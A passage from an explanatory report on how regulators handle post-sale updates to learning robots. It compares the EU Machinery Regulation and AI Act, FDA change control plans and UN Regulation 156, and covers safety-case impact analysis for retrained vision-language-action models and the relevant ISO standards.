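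From January 2027 until the August 2028 deadline, manufacturers could sell robots under the Machinery Regulation without meeting the AI Act's extra requirements, though the Regulation's own limits on learning will apply throughout. The dispute about "self-evolving" also matters for the AI Act, because this part of the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen person detector doesn't need one under the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act's extra requirements may not apply to it either.

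### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed scheme for approving changes before they exist. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since 2022, the law has allowed it to include a predetermined change control plan in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, describes three parts:

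- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists specific changes that it can test. It explains whether software or staff will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same change.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria chosen beforehand and deliver the update. A version that fails the tests doesn't go out.
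- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

For the cart, such a plan could be a single line that allows training to change k as long as k stays between 0.4 and 1.8 and the robot's load doesn't change. Each release would then need only a comparison of numbers.

For a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a plan might allow retraining on new objects while the guard and the robot's top speed stay the same. The protocol could require each candidate to match both the originally approved version and the best version since, with an error budget shared among releases. The plan's assessment of combined effects would help catch small permitted losses that add up. A plan that simply allowed "continuous improvement from fleet data" would give the FDA nothing specific to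 assess.

No US agency approves the behaviour of ordinary warehouse or household robots before sale, so their makers have nobody to submit such a plan to.

The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. But if the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The documentation must describe both the changes and the technical measures that keep the system compliant. This is more demanding than the Machinery Regulation's wording, "foreseen or planned", because the exemption depends on a written description in the assessed file.

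Under the Omnibus, this rule no longer applies directly to machinery. The new delegated acts don't have to copy it, because it is not in the articles they must reflect. But they must reflect the AI Act's documentation requirements, which include the description of planned changes, so machine makers may eventually have to provide this description anyway. AI in medical devices, including surgical robots, remains under the AI Act.

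### Certifying the manufacturer's update process

Road vehicles already get frequent software updates, and under UN Regulation 156, authorities check how the manufacturer manages them. The EU has required compliance for all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, which lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer has to:

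1. identify the old and new software versions, and the vehicles that will get the update;
2. check that the update is compatible with those vehicles and with their other systems;
3. decide whether it affects anything that the authority approved, adds or alters functions, or affects other systems needed for safe driving;
4. record the results, and apply for an extension or a new approval if an approved characteristic is affected.

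An identification number links a vehicle's software to its approval under a particular regulation, such as the one on steering. The number changes when an update leads to an extension of that approval or a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates under its certified process without a separate decision by the authority.

Records from a regression gate would fit this scheme well, as would a proof that an update stays within a certified region. But the certificate shows that the manufacturer has a process for assessing updates, not that its conclusion about any one update is correct. Regulation 156 also requires that if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle either returns to its previous software or is put in a safe state. This protects against a bad installation, but Waymo's school-bus fault came from a release that installed correctly. In the US, where manufacturers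 certify their own vehicles, that fault led to a recall.

Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. New weights sent out by a fleet learner fit this definition. A robot that adjusted its own weights during use would receive no package, so a similar rule for robots would need different wording to cover this case.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed draft global rules for automated driving systems and sent them on for adoption. The rules would go further than an audit of updates by requiring the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, monitor its vehicles in service, and report safety problems.

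### Which claims an update reopens

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It makes a broad claim, such as "this robot can safely restock shelves while customers are present". It supports that claim with narrower ones, each based on evidence such as a proof, a test record or a design document. It also lists its assumptions, such as the heaviest load the robot will carry.

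When something changes, engineers carry out a change impact analysis. They list every changed item, find the evidence that depends on it, and decide whether each piece is still valid. If not, they reopen the claims that rest on it. Take a shelf-stocking robot with a VLA and a separate guard, after an update that changes only the VLA's weights:

| Claim | Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|---|
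| The emergency stop cuts power to the motors | Hardware tests | Still valid |
| The guard keeps the arm from hitting a detected person | Proof using a model of the arm | Still valid if the proof allows any command |
| The detector finds people in time | Tests in shops | Still valid only if the detector is separate and the robot moves no faster than in the tests |
| The guard rarely has to intervene | Logs from the old version | Reopened |
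| The VLA slows down near people without the guard's help | Proof or tests of the old weights | Reopened, unless the new weights are in a certified region |
| The robot doesn't drop heavy goods | Task trials | Reopened |

In ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change to the voice menu can't affect the braking code. They usually can't isolate a change this way in a neural network, because most weights contribute to many behaviours. When they analyse a retrained VLA, they therefore tend to have to re-examine every claim about the VLA itself. Freezing part of the network doesn't avoid this, as GR00T's forgetting showed.

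Engineers can limit re-verification by building the controller from separate parts, but they have to find the hidden links between those parts. In one of the filters described earlier, the guard used part of the VLA's network to decide which object the arm could touch. If engineers listed the VLA and the guard as separate items in their analysis, they would wrongly keep the guard's evidence after the VLA changed. The analysis also needs separate entries for the software that scales the VLA's outputs, any written memory that a planner uses, and the assumed payload.

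Nobody can do this analysis by hand for each version of a controller that changes every few minutes. A maker could do it once for the class of permitted updates, but the claims that remain valid would then need evidence that holds for every version in the class.

### Standards for humanoids and learned safety functions

Standards turn general legal duties into specific tests and design rules, but the standards for learning robots are incomplete. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids. These robots need their own rules because cutting the power isn't enough to stop them safely. ISO's robotics committee was still working on an early draft of ISO 25785-1 in 2025.

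The main published document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. As IBF Solutions explains, it describes the risks of using AI in safety functions and the methods available for controlling them. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function and AI that only affects one indirectly, for example by causing the safety function to act more often. A VLA behind a guard belongs in the second group. Updating the VLA could still affect safety, because a guard designed for occasional use might have to intervene continually.

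A technical report only gives information. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples, but it too was still a draft in 2025. Until such standards are available, each manufacturer and notified body has to work out for itself how much evidence a retrained safety function needs.

The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, would allow alternatives to fixed or interlocked guards where these aren't practical. At the European Commission's April 2026 meeting, France pointed out that this appears to conflict with the Machinery Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. A robot that walks among people can't work behind a fence. If software protects people instead, their safety will depend on something that updates can change.

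### How much freedom should makers have?

The case for flexibility is partly about safety. If every update needed outside approval, repairs would be delayed too, and a robot with a known fault would stay in service or stand idle until the fix was approved. Learning can also make a robot more reliable, as it did in AgiBot's four-hour run. The other concern is cost. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union's recitals, and few of them could pay for an outside assessment every month.

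The objection on behalf of workers is that they bear the risk of a change they may not know about. Someone who works beside a robot relies on knowing how fast it moves and when it stops, and an overnight update can make that knowledge wrong. EU law requires employers to have work equipment inspected after modifications that could make it unsafe, but an employer can't arrange this if the manufacturer doesn't explain what has changed. The EU's regulation requires self-evolving machines to communicate their planned actions clearly to operators. This helps operators anticipate the next movement, but it doesn't tell them that the robot has been updated.

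The regulation also gives an injured worker or a trade union no right to see the version log or the decision data, which exist only to show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Authorities may also learn of problems slowly. The Commission uses accident data from member states to revise the list of high-risk machines, but member states have to send this data only every five years, and a robot updated weekly would go through about 260 versions in that time.

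Advance approval can answer much of this objection if the plan sets limits that an outsider can check and the manufacturer tells users about each change. The FDA's scheme comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The Machinery Regulation similarly lets manufacturers make planned changes, but for most robots nobody outside the company has to see the plan before the first update goes out.
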